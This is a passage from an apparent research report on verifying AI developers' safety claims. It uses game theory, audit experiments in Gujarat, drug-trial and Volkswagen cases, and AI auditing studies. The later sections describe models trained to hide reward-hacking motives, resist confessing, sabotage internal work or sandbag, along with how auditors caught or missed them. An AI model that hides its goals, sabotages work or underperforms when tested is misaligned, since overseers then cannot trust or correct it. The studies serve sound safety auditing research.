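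Receivers could also compare statements from several senders. In some models, two informed senders with different biases reveal everything, because the receiver can respond to any disagreement in a way that hurts both. But both senders have to know the truth. A rival AI company knows little about another developer's models, so competition between developers doesn't provide a second informed sender. An employee who speaks out could fill that role, and so could an outside assessor with enough access.

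Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which recipients ignore every message, so the sender has no reason to make them informative. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd when people share a language and have compatible interests. In practice, they argue, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" That question is hard for recipients to answer when the sender is an AI developer. The calculation above assumed that they knew the bias was 0.1. Recipients who don't know whether it is 0.05 or 0.3 can't tell whether a "low" rating is moderately informative or worthless.

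These models also assume that the sender knows the truth, so they don't cover honest mistakes.

### When silence is bad news

Cheap-talk models allow the sender to say anything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, instead considers a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom proves that the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant, including the bad facts, and credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

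Smith's *Voluntary Disclosure; Product Markets* illustrates the reasoning with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and those above that figure have a reason to reveal their grades too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until no student gains by staying silent.

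If unravelling worked for AI, recipients would infer that a developer that published no results on biological weapons had bad ones. But they would have to be able to check the results that developers did publish. Otherwise, a developer with bad results could report good ones. Smith mentions audits and the threat of litigation as reasons why disclosures might be truthful. Unravelling therefore can't replace outside checks, because it depends on them or on something else that keeps developers honest.

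Recipients also need to know when something is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that his model makes the extreme assumption that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one presented. A busy reader of a 186-page risk report is in a similar position.

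Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information when disclosing it would not affect their companies' future earnings. In the version of his model that Smith presents, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

Suppose developers can run a safety test with scores from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a safer model and all scores are equally likely. If outsiders know that half of developers have run the test, but not which half, Smith's equation implies that developers with scores below about 0.41 will stay silent. Even if nine out of ten have run it, those with scores below about 0.24 can still stay silent. Developers that have no result also suffer, because outsiders assume their models are worse than average.

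Outsiders often don't know which tests an AI developer has run. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. One remedy would be a complete list of the tests a developer has run. Even if the list didn't include results, recipients could treat any result the developer didn't disclose as bad news. Someone with internal access would have to confirm that the list was complete.

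Legitimate secrets cause a similar problem. Smith shows that companies disclose only when the benefit exceeds the cost. On the same scale, if disclosing a score costs a developer the equivalent of 0.1, developers with scores below 0.2 stay silent. A reader who sees a redaction in a risk report can't tell whether it conceals an embarrassing result or instructions for a weapon. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing broad findings widely and reserving the detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Such a body could read the redacted material and tell everyone else whether the developer had cut any bad news, without revealing the secrets.

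### How good an audit has to be

Suppose 70% of models are safe, and recipients will rely on a model only if they are at least 80% sure that it is safe. If every developer says "safe" regardless of the truth, recipients learn nothing from the claim. They remain only 70% sure that any given model is safe, so they rely on none, which also hurts the developers whose models are safe.

Now suppose an auditor examines every claim. The auditor never rejects a true claim and catches a false one with probability q. All the safe models pass, along with a fraction 1 − q of the unsafe ones. After a clean audit, the probability that a model is safe is:

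0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − q))

This reaches 0.8 when q is about 0.42.

| Chance of catching a false claim (q) | Probability that a model is safe after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 |

An audit that misses more than half of all false claims can therefore be good enough for a recipient who needs to be only 80% sure. But someone deciding about a possible catastrophe would want to be much surer, and to reach 99% the audit would have to catch about 98% of false claims. Auditors also wrongly reject some safe models. If they rejected a tenth of them, the audit would have to catch 47.5% of false claims to reach even the 80% standard.

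It also matters who designs the audit. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30% and will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor can choose how to investigate but must report the result honestly. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result raises the probability of guilt to 50%, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty.

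By the same reasoning, a developer designing its own audit would want q to be about 0.42 and no higher, because recipients would then rely on every model that passed. About 87.5% of models would pass, though only 70% were safe. The developer would have chosen the weakest test that recipients would accept, even though nobody had lied about the results or misunderstood them. Recipients would learn more if they or an independent assessor decided what to test.

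### Penalties and deterrence

The calculations so far assume that developers make the same claims whether or not anyone checks them. But if lying carries a penalty, an audit can also stop false claims before anyone makes them. Suppose a developer gains 10 from an undetected lie and loses 40 if the auditor catches it. On average, a lie is worth:

10 × (1 − q) − 40 × q = 10 − 50q

Lying no longer benefits a developer once q exceeds 0.2. Developers that know their models are unsafe then stop calling them safe, so recipients can believe the safety claims that developers still make. Without the penalty, an audit with a q of 0.2 would leave recipients only 74% sure that a model called safe is safe, which is too low for them to rely on the claim. A penalty can therefore make safety claims believable even when the audit is too weak to persuade anyone by itself.

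More generally, q, the chance that the audit catches a lie, must exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If a false claim helped a developer release a very profitable model and was worth 1,000, a penalty of 40 would deter it only if the audit caught more than 96% of lies. If the audit caught only 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 4,000, so the size of statutory fines for false statements matters.

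The remaining problem is honest mistakes. Suppose half of the unsafe models belong to developers that sincerely believe they are safe. With q just above 0.2, the liars withdraw but the mistaken developers do not, and a clean audit leaves recipients about 85% sure that the model is safe. To raise that figure, the auditor has to get better at finding errors.

Penalties can also discourage developers from looking for problems or reporting them. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, developers without legal protection may have strong reasons to suppress information about a danger they have not yet fixed. Brundage and colleagues describe safe harbours as a way to avoid this problem. Companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them can receive reduced penalties or immunity, though some serious or bad-faith cases are excluded.

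### Reputation

A developer that speaks to the same people year after year risks losing their trust if they catch it lying. This risk can keep it honest without an auditor, provided that they eventually discover the truth and the developer values their future trust more than what it could gain by lying now.

Joel Sobel's "A Theory of Credibility" (1985) shows how a record of honesty can mislead. A recipient doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend, who shares the recipient's interests, or an enemy. An enemy tells the truth while little is at stake to gain the recipient's trust, then lies when the stakes are high enough to justify losing it. A developer's accurate record on deadlines and filters is therefore weaker evidence about its catastrophic risk claims than it looks, because a dishonest developer would have good reason to build one. The record is better evidence of competence, because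 a careless developer can't make its claims accurate just by deciding to.

Reputation is also a weak deterrent against false claims about rare disasters. Suppose a developer conceals a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, and only a catastrophe would expose the lie. Over five years, the chance of exposure is about 5%. To deter a lie worth 10, the developer's reputation would have to be worth about 200. If the chance of exposure were 50%, a reputation worth 20 would be enough. A large enough catastrophe might even destroy the company, leaving it no reputation to lose.

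### Costs of lying

Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. Many people find lying unpleasant, and a company that lies also has to find employees who will help it or keep quiet. Both can discourage lying even if no outsider would discover the lie.

The costs of lying need to be substantial to make much difference. In Kartik (2003), *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, a sender can use both cheap talk and messages that are costly to falsify. As that cost becomes small, the results approach those of pure cheap talk. Kartik's later paper, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), shows that senders who find lying costly may still exaggerate. Recipients can correct for this over part of the range of claims, but the most favourable claims end up sounding alike. For an AI developer, those would be the strongest assurances of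 safety, which recipients most need to tell apart.

Lying costs are likely to discourage a false statement about whether a test took place, because the people involved know what happened. They have less effect on an overall judgement that catastrophic risk is "low", because a developer can reach that judgement through a series of optimistic assumptions without anyone involved feeling that they have lied.

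### Costly signals

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. For a signal to distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones, the unsafe ones must lose more by sending it. A developer that delays a release for six months may lose as much money with a safe model as with a dangerous one, so the delay alone doesn't show which it has.

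A bond could convey more information. Suppose a developer promises to pay 100 if its model causes a specified harm within a year, and recipients' trust is worth 10 to it. If the chance of that harm is 1% for a safe model and 20% for an unsafe one, the bond costs the safe model's developer 1 on average and the unsafe model's developer 20, so only the developer with the safe model will offer it.

The same bond fails when the catastrophe is rare. If its chance is 1 in 10,000 with the safe model and 1 in 100 with the unsafe one, the bond costs the developers 0.01 and 1 on average, so both offer it and recipients learn nothing. The bond would have to exceed 1,000 to deter the developer with the unsafe model. A company may not have that much money, especially after a catastrophe, and the threat of losing more than it owns doesn't deter it any further.

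Inviting outside assessors can itself be a costly signal, because it is riskier for a developer with something to hide. If assessors were competent and access was easy and safe to give, recipients could treat a refusal as bad news, much as employers would if a student refused to reveal a grade. Real security concerns weaken this inference because they give developers with nothing to hide a reason to refuse too. Methods that let assessors check claims without exposing secrets would make a refusal harder to excuse.

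### Admissions against interest

Game theory supports the idea that people can believe admissions like Anthropic's about its contractor filters without checking them. As Wolitzky notes, a sender who wants to seem as good as possible can credibly "confess" to being the worst type.

However, an admission must really be against the speaker's interest to carry information. A developer that says its model is dangerously good at breaking into computers may alarm regulators but impress investors and customers. An admission that its own safeguard failed is harder to explain as advertising, but the developer may still gain from it. Smith notes that managers may disclose bad news to build a reputation for being forthcoming, or because they fear litigation if they delay. A developer could likewise admit a small failure to make people more likely to believe a larger reassurance.

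Recipients also can't infer much when a developer admits no problem because, as in Dye's model, a developer that conceals a problem looks the same as one that hasn't found any. If the risk is catastrophic but rare, there may be no early accident to reveal the problem.

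## Experiments and records from outside AI

Game theorists usually assume that people mislead each other whenever they benefit from it, and that listeners know this and discount what they hear. Economists have tested both assumptions in games played by volunteers. Other researchers have compared what companies told regulators, doctors and car buyers with evidence the companies had not chosen.

### Volunteers tell more truth than theory predicts

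Cai and Wang (2006) had volunteers play a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's game, in which one player sends a message that the other can't check. They varied how far the two players' interests diverged.

As Crawford and Sobel had predicted, messages carried less information when interests diverged more, and average earnings were very close to those predicted. But senders revealed more, and receivers relied on them more, than the theory allows. Economists call this overcommunication. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found it again when they repeated a later experiment of the same kind with Taiwanese volunteers. It is also a standard finding in the 25 years of experiments summarized in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*.

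Many senders exaggerate naively, by adding some amount to the true number. In theory this can't last, because receivers would correct for it and senders would then exaggerate more, but many volunteers never take that next step. They may learn to, since in repeated play with several senders, exaggeration has grown until communication broke down.

Senders might tell the truth because they dislike lying or because they don't think the game through. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, tried to separate these explanations and found that the vast majority of truthful behaviour in the strategic game was also the sender's best move, given what the sender believed. If so, much of the honesty in these experiments depends on beliefs that could change. A developer with lawyers, investors and a communications department may well have thought harder about its audience than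 an experimental subject new to the game.

Frechette (2017) directly compared verifiable and unverifiable messages in an experiment. Senders conveyed more when receivers could verify the information, and receivers responded to it more. The difference was larger than theory predicted, because senders revealed more than predicted when their messages were verifiable and less than predicted when they were not. The second result seems to contradict Cai and Wang. One possible reason is that Frechette's experiment also varied whether senders could commit in advance to a way of reporting, which changes what the theory predicts.

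### Listeners think too well of silence

According to the unravelling argument, people who could prove good news but say nothing must have bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using senders who could reveal or withhold what they knew but could not misstate it. The senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were too generous to senders who disclosed nothing, both in their actions and in the beliefs they stated. The senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much the senders withheld.

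Generous guesses like these stop the unravelling. If developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and recipients who see no score always guess 0.4, every developer with a score below 0.4 does better by staying silent. The average score of these silent developers is only 0.2.

Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback". People who buy from the same shop every week soon learn what it means when the shop doesn't mention something about a product. Readers of a risk report rarely get such feedback, because nobody tells them afterwards what the developer left out, and the catastrophes in question are too rare for readers to learn from experience.

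These experiments suggest that a developer's unchecked reports deserve more belief than pure theory would give them, but that most readers will be less suspicious of omissions than they should be. That strengthens the case for having an outside assessor confirm that a developer's list of tests is complete. This is an extrapolation from volunteers in short games, and a company with billions of dollars at stake could behave better or worse.

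### Auditors in Gujarat

Outside assessors can also have a stake in the result, especially if the company under review hires them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this problem, run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

In 1996 the state's High Court had ordered highly polluting plants to hire certified auditors. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports.

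Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and chose 233 at random for a new one, which differed in four ways:

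- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

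Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the repeat readings showed that 59% were over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeats. Auditors had reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, presumably because writing down a figure that would just pass was cheaper than measuring.

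Across all pollutants, the results for the two groups of plants were as follows.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Auditor assigned, centrally paid and re-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a reading the auditor passed was really within the limit | 66% | 92% |

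The last row follows from the other two, assuming that auditors never failed a legal reading. A regulator who knew nothing about a particular plant could have put the chance that a reading was legal at 56%. A pass from an auditor the plant had hired would have raised that to only 66%, because such auditors reported only about a third of violations. Assigned auditors reported about 86%. Someone who needed to be 80% sure that a reading was legal could have relied on a pass from an assigned auditor but not from a hired one.

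Both sets of auditors had the same access to the plants. They could take samples at the same points and compare them with the same legal limits. Many of the audit firms were also the same. Nine worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and these firms reported fewer passes and higher pollution at the plants where they had been assigned. So the result doesn't depend on the new system having attracted more honest firms. It also counts against relying on credentials, since every auditor in the old system had them.

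Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than the comparison group's, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The proportion of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's focus on severe violations, which gave the worst polluters the most reason to cut pollution once readings were honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of those against plants at over ten times the limit.

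The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without auditing any better, and even with some re-checking, an auditor who hoped for repeat business would still want a reputation for leniency. The study was also too short to show whether the colleges would eventually start colluding with the auditors.

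Non-experimental evidence from finance points the same way. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared credit ratings from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of making public companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform of American auditing did not include this requirement.

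### Antidepressant trials and the regulator's files

The Gujarat sample included both good and bad plants. The next three cases are well known because someone found a discrepancy, so they don't show how often companies mislead people. They are better evidence of what outsiders needed to detect the discrepancies.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a drug's trials before a company can sell the drug in the United States, but doctors mostly learn about the same trials from journals. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles. According to American Medical News (2008), 94% of the trials appeared positive in the published literature, but the FDA counted only 51% as positive when it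 analyzed both published and unpublished data.

Unpublished trials explain part of the difference. Psychiatric News reports that companies had run 74 trials, of which 51 were published. Of the published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of the 74 (51%) positive. So even if journals had published every trial that the FDA judged positive, at least ten of the trials that looked positive in print must have been ones the FDA had not judged positive. Readers could not have corrected for this by allowing for unpublished trials, because these trials had been published.

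The FDA had seen all the data and approved each of the drugs. The researchers' pooled analysis found that every drug worked better than a placebo, though less well than the published trials alone suggested.

Researchers could make the discovery because the FDA's complete file included trials whatever their results. They could compare it with the journals and see what was missing or different. The FDA had held this information all along, but the journals doctors relied on had still not been corrected. The public could be left in a similar position if an assessor sees everything inside an AI company but can publish little of it.

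Newer antidepressants have a better publication record than the older ones, though the sample is small. In an update, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) checked whether each trial of the newer drugs had been published with a conclusion that matched the FDA's. All 15 positive trials had, but only 7 of the 15 negative ones had.

### Study 329

A regulator's review is already someone's reading of the data. In the case of Study 329, researchers went back to the trial's own records.

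The drug company SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested the antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents with major depression. The trial compared it with an older drug, imipramine, and with a placebo, and neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was taking which. The 2001 journal article on the trial described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective".

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) reanalysed the same trial and reached the opposite conclusion. MDedge reports that scores on a standard depression scale fell by an average of 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with placebo. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Neither drug beat placebo on any main or secondary outcome specified in advance. The reanalysis also found clinically significant increases in harm with both drugs.

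The reanalysis needed no new patients. Doshi (2015) describes it as drawing on tens of thousands of pages of original trial documents, which had previously been confidential, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Reanalysis of Antidepressant Trial Leads to Major Shake-up*. GSK had this material from the start, while a doctor deciding whether to prescribe paroxetine in 2001 had only the article. The trial's protocol mattered as much as the patient data, because without it nobody could tell which outcomes GSK had promised to judge the drug by. The correction took 14 years, and by then GSK had already paid a $3 billion fine, partly for fraudulently promoting paroxetine.

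### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's fraud without confidential documents and without setting out to find it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know whether diesel cars could be clean in everyday driving. Evidence from Europe had made this doubtful, and the ICCT hoped that cars built for stricter American rules would give European governments a better example.

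The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) hired engineers at West Virginia University. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment to measure exhaust gases on the road. They drove set routes in California and took one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*). Two of the cars were also tested in the California air regulator's laboratory. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project award at about $69,000, less than a quarter of the lowest estimate that Brundage and colleagues give for their lightest AI audit.

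Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Yet Volkswagen had certified its diesels for sale. Neither manufacturers' data on cars in use nor the federal regulator's spot checks, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year, had revealed a problem. The company had installed a "defeat device", software that ran the emission controls properly when it detected an official test.

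The engineers had the equivalent of black-box access, since they could drive the cars and measure their emissions but could not inspect the software. This let them refute the claim that the cars were clean, but not explain why they were dirty. They submitted their report in May 2014, and ICCT informed both regulators and alerted Volkswagen to a possible issue. Thiruvengadam (2019) dates the company's admission to California's regulator to 3 September 2015, almost 16 months later, after a voluntary recall and further official investigation. Getting the explanation took regulators with the power to keep cars off the market.

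### How far these cases apply to AI

The Gujarat finding about who hires the auditor probably applies best to AI, because it concerns a motive rather than a method of measurement. An AI assessor who wants the developer's next contract has the same reason to be lenient. The remedy, assigning auditors at random, would be harder to copy. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the experiment, and any competent firm could learn what it needed about a textile plant in a few visits. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must invest heavily in understanding a client, as an auditor of a frontier AI company surely would.

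Re-checking would work for some AI claims. A fixed copy of a model is in one way easier to retest than a chimney, because it doesn't change between visits. If a developer reports that its filter blocked 99 of 100 requests, a second team with the same model, filter and requests could repeat the count. But nobody can check "catastrophic risk is low" by repeating a measurement, so there is no way to score assessors' accuracy or pay them for it. Much of the disagreement about AI is also about whether a test measures the danger at all, and repeating the test would not resolve that.

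The comparison Turner and colleagues made is promising for AI because it needs no agreed unit of danger. Someone only needs a full list of the tests a developer ran, to compare with those in the published report. But it is hard to decide what belongs on the list. A drug trial has to be planned because it recruits patients and takes months, whereas an AI researcher can run an evaluation in an afternoon, change the prompt and run it again. A workable rule might cover only the tests a developer names in advance as grounds for a decision.

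Reanalyzing AI tests the way Study 329 was reanalyzed would also require advance commitments. Test logs can be as informative as patient records, and an assessor could rescore them. But the Study 329 reanalysis was persuasive because the protocol named the outcomes and psychiatrists already had a standard scale for measuring them. AI developers set thresholds in advance, but these leave more room for argument. In 2026, Anthropic and METR looked at much the same models and disagreed about whether they might have crossed one.

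Outsiders can try the safeguards of AI products on public sale, which is fairly close to a road test. They can't do this with internal models like Model 2, which nobody outside the company can use. Even with public products, a test differs from ordinary use. The engineers could measure a car's exhaust while it was being driven normally on the road, but an outsider who writes questions for a model is still testing it, and a model that could recognise a test might behave differently elsewhere. The best evidence of how it behaves elsewhere is in the records of real customers' use, which the developer holds.

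## Tests of how much outsiders can find with different levels of access

The engineers who caught Volkswagen had only the equivalent of black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that AI auditors need more. At the time, as far as the public knew, developers that let outsiders test their leading models gave those outsiders little more than black-box access. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

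### The argument for more than prompts

A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter and will probably miss a fault that only an unusual input triggers. The auditor also sees the model and its filters as one system, so it can't tell which one produced a refusal. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The range of behaviour to cover has also grown since 2024. Apollo Research (2026), an outside evaluator where three of the paper's authors worked, points out that developers now give models goals and tools and let them choose their own strategies, which makes their behaviour harder to predict or verify.

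With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which inputs are most likely to make a model fail instead of searching blindly. The auditor can also study the model's internal activity, or train it a little further (fine-tuning) to see whether a dormant ability appears. Having the weights doesn't provide what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box access", so someone with a complete copy of a model still can't see what data it was trained on or how the company chose its tests.

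*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives black-box testing more credit. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but one that produces evidence about the particular system being audited, works regardless of what is inside that system, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also holds that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, a claim that has since become much harder to defend.

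Casper and colleagues list what auditors could do with each kind of access, but don't measure how much more an auditor with greater access would find. Measuring that requires a model with a known fault.

### A hidden motive with a known answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) used training data to give a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive at Anthropic. The motive was reward hacking, which means winning high scores from the training process without doing what the model's designers wanted. They also trained the model to keep this motive secret, then asked teams of researchers to investigate it without telling them what was wrong.

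Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. Noticing a habit like the chocolate was not enough for an auditor to succeed. The auditor had to identify the single motive behind all the habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed, and no team can repeat the test once it knows the answer. Later researchers therefore gave the same test to AI agents, which can start over as often as needed.

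In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools to read its internal activity. The agent found the model's hidden motive in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it settled on an early theory and stopped looking. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this test to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate its ability.

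Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic's 2026 work helps separate their effects. Before that, interpretability tools had helped in this game by leading the auditor to the training data that caused the problem. Without that data, agents won less than 3% of the time, even with several interpretability tools. Access to the weights helped auditors little unless they could also see the training data.

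A newer tool changed this somewhat. It uses two extra copies of the model. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a few paragraphs of English, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the English alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the English has to carry information about the numbers. Agents with this tool but no training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time.

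That is a clear gain for white-box access, though the agents still failed in about six attempts out of seven. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that the tool's explanations often get the theme right but include false details, for example by naming a particular king when the text had mentioned only the dynasty. They look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

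The puzzle probably also exaggerates the value of training data, because the researchers planted the motive through that data, which therefore contained evidence of it. Anthropic warns that a real fault might come from extremely rare examples, or from no particular examples at all.

### When prompting beats looking inside

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They used 14 faults, including flattery, made-up citations and a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each fault in some models by training on documents that described it, and in others by training on conversations that demonstrated it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

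The auditor was again an AI agent, this time running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Runs that found the fault |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
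| Chat, plus one of three other ways of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus one of those three with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that pushes the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three other ways of prompting were to write the start of the model's reply, to have the model write the user's next message, and to have it continue plain text outside any conversation. None requires looking inside the model. When a second AI generated the prompts, these were the three most successful tools in the study, ahead of every white-box tool, though the best white-box tools helped with some models. The honesty tool did harm because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

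One planted fault made the models give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and no white-box tool helped. But when the agent had the models write the user's side of the conversation, they kept inventing users from Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A different fault was a bias against AI regulation. On one model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 14 with a white-box tool that describes internal activity in words, and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

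These results weaken the claim that auditors always need the weights, but they don't show that an ordinary customer's access is enough. A chat product might not let users write the model's replies or turn off the conversation format, so outsiders may need the developer's cooperation even for some kinds of black-box testing. Casper and colleagues advise that audit reports state exactly what access the auditors had. That advice applies here too, since a "black-box" result could be 35% or 58% depending on the access.

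The agent's skill was another limit. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, it never used the tool. In other runs, the tools produced the evidence but the agent misread it. For example, it labelled a model as a flatterer when the model was growing more and more enthusiastic. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such gaps to narrow as agents improve. Agents much stronger than Haiku 4.5 are already available, and the tools may rank differently when a stronger agent uses them.

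Every model in the study had a fault, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. An assessor who gave a regulator ten suspicions, of which at most one was correct, would have verified little.

### Telling faulty models from sound ones

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work inside Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

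This was done without examining the models' weights. The agent on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they meant to cause harm, but lost this evidence when it averaged its scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A developer that published only the summary would have wrongly reassured readers about two saboteurs, even without intending to hide anything.

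The test was easy in one important way, as its title indicates, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. But it also shows that it helps to know where to look. The saboteurs misbehaved mostly on Anthropic's own work, and the researchers note that without relevant data, these models would be hard to distinguish from harmless ones. An outside assessor who had the weights but didn't know how the company uses its models internally might have tested them on the wrong tasks.

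The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a harder version with FAR.AI and Anthropic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability on some tests. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting quirks. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

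In the first round, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors of signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models. One in four of the models they flagged was sandbagging, compared with the two in five expected from picking at random. The probes did better than prompting, but they also reacted to the quirks, and the team didn't know when to trust them.

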